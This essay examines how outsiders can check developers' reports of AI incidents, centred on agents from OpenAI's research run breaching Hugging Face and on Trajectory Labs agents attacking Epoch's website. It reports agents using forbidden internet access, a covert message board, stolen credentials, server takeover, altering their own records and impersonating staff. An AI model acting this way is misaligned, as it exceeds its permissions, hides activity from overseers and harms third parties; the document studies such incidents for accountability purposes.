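The two reports agree on when the attack happened and which two models took part. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to its internal research model, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be, because both reports depend on OpenAI's records. OpenAI also drew on the work of Wijk and colleagues, who relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for technical details of the attack.

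The end of the attack has the best independent confirmation. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and agents in transcripts from OpenAI's systems remark that their credentials had stopped working. Neither company could easily have arranged for the two sets of records to match.

A reader can also find places where the accounts don't quite agree. OpenAI writes that an agent found and shared 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on 10 July, while the investigators mention two that worked. Perhaps the other twelve failed, but OpenAI's wording suggests otherwise. According to the investigators, OpenAI also said that a change of server on 6 July erased the agents' earlier messages, but OpenAI writes in its own report that it preserved the old server's storage. If the messages are still in that storage, somebody could use them to check OpenAI's assurance that nothing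 critical happened between 26 June and 6 July.

The largest gap concerns what OpenAI's staff knew. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that it didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the server. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the breach began the next day.

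OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this sequence, and it concedes that earlier signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or its significance, although other staff had noticed it weeks before. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine this. The security company CrowdStrike, engaged to help validate key findings, was working for OpenAI. A regulator deciding when OpenAI should have acted would have to start with the company's own account.

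### Checking for what the report leaves out

A report can be accurate, with no false statements, but incomplete because it leaves out something important. Completeness is harder for an outsider to check than accuracy because the outsider doesn't know what to ask for.

METR and Redwood found a good way to test whether the set of transcripts they received was complete. OpenAI had given them about 285, which it selected by searching for known signs of the attack. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board, identified 15 about Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

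OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable agent behind another six. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support that claim, because with one miss in 100, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 94.6%. The sample also can't reveal agents that communicated only outside the board.

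The larger set changed the findings as well as the numbers. The investigators learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully altered their own records. A report published after two visits could have been accurate throughout and still have missed one of the investigation's most important results.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to analyse this material. In one case, its description of an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was malicious. The October guidance, published two months later, recommends human verification of key facts and cross-checks by models from a different family.

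### Access and freedom to publish

The scope of an investigation also affects what readers learn. Before visiting OpenAI, METR had called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thought such an investigation could take weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI had six days on site and seven agreed questions, none about causes in training.

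The investigators took no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They admit that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in their public report, compared with more than 100 in their private one. They marked paraphrases with special brackets and stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This statement is useful because readers learn whether the omissions matter without seeing the omitted material, but it covers only the questions the investigators were allowed to ask.

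A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, can subpoena evidence, and doesn't need a company's permission to publish its findings.

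In September, Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. Like the NTSB, it would have no power to regulate.

### Confirmation from both sides

An easier check is for the developer and the affected party to each publish an account. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI agents, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, did this in November. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes what happened.

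In October, Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on Epoch's live website, tried to break into it and posed as Epoch's staff. Trajectory Labs redirected them to a copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. Neely says nobody was harmed. The two organisations published their accounts on the same day, though no regulator required them to.

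Epoch and Trajectory Labs each had evidence the other lacked. A website's owner can record which requests arrived and when, while the tester knows which model it ran, what it told the model to do and why nobody stopped it. If Trajectory Labs had left out the second return to the live site, Epoch could have used its logs to expose the omission. Neely thinks both sides stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish.

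Trajectory Labs also wrote about its own lapse in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch couldn't have discovered this from its own logs, so a second account can't confirm everything. Two parties that publish together may also have agreed on what to leave out. Epoch proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor the test while it runs and report fully afterwards. If the affected party had consented, it would at least know which records to keep.

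### Incidents that nobody reports

Checking reports can't reveal incidents that were never reported. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent cases from researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

An investigation of one incident sometimes turns up others. OpenAI's report mentions that in May, agents in a separate research run had used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no connection with the July breach, but this looks like a control incident in its own right, and Hugging Face's customers might have wanted to know about it before August.

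Where two groups look for incidents separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose developers report 30 incidents, outsiders find 20, and 12 are on both lists. The outsiders found 12 of the developers' 30, or 40%. If they found 40% of all incidents, their 20 imply a total of

30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50.

The lists contain 38 different incidents, so about 12 remain unknown. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Incidents that are easy to notice tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if journalists look mainly for cases that developers have hidden. Both groups must also define an incident the same way, and they currently don't.

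Decoys can measure more directly how often developers report incidents. The October guidance recommends "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. An outsider could run some without telling developers where they are. If the decoys detected ten visits by agents and developers reported four, the reporting rate for that kind of incident would be about 40%, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%. The method works only if the outsider can tell an AI agent from an ordinary hacker and identify the agent's developer.

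Neither method finds an incident that stays inside the developer's own systems. To find one, an auditor could pick random entries from the network logs and check which agent produced each one and whether it had permission. Random checks would miss very rare events, so the auditor should concentrate on actions that the controls blocked or that reached unexpected addresses. Employees may also report such incidents. California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain catastrophic risks, but it probably would not cover a report about a few false visa applications.

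### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Keeping and sharing more records can be dangerous. Transcripts from the Hugging Face case contain stolen credentials and attack methods, and transcripts of a product in normal use may contain a customer's medical questions. Participants in NIST's workshop recognized the conflict between preserving prompts for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. European privacy law also generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

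Hash chains can ease this conflict a little. If a developer builds the chain from fingerprints of the entries instead of the entries, it can later delete a customer's prompt and keep only the fingerprint. An outsider can still check the rest of the chain and see that something is missing. As with a commitment to a short secret, each fingerprint would need a random number, which the developer would delete along with the prompt.

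Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold evidence from an investigator than from the public. OpenAI let three outsiders read over a thousand raw transcripts, so it evidently considered the risk manageable. Its own report disclosed much less. The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning by the models or OpenAI's staff.

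In aviation, a workable compromise lets the NTSB listen to a cockpit voice recording and publish a transcript of the relevant parts, but not release the recording itself. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. AI developers have no such protection, and the October guidance doesn't address legal privilege. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to run investigations under counsel's direction where appropriate, to preserve whatever protection exists. This is sensible for a company, but it could keep the most informative documents from anyone who wants to check its report.

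### How much checking developers accept after an incident

OpenAI accepted more checking than it had first agreed to. It answered questions while its own investigation was still under way and supplied better data after the outsiders showed that the first set was inadequate. This fits the technical explanation, since skilled people got material that other developers could learn from. The economic explanation is also relevant, because the breach was already public and OpenAI had little to gain from keeping the basic facts secret.

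The limits fit the autonomy explanation best. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates and excluded its own decisions from the investigation. It let outsiders check what its agents had done, but not what its staff had known or whether its repairs would work. Security concerns can't fully explain these limits, because a record of who received an alert on 27 June would be much more useful to California's attorney general, who has since sued the company, than to an attacker, who would gain little from it.

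Trajectory Labs was more open about its own management, but it is a small company, it had caused little damage, and Epoch was about to publish as well. No leading developer has let an independent investigator examine the decisions its staff made before a serious incident and publish the findings without needing its approval.
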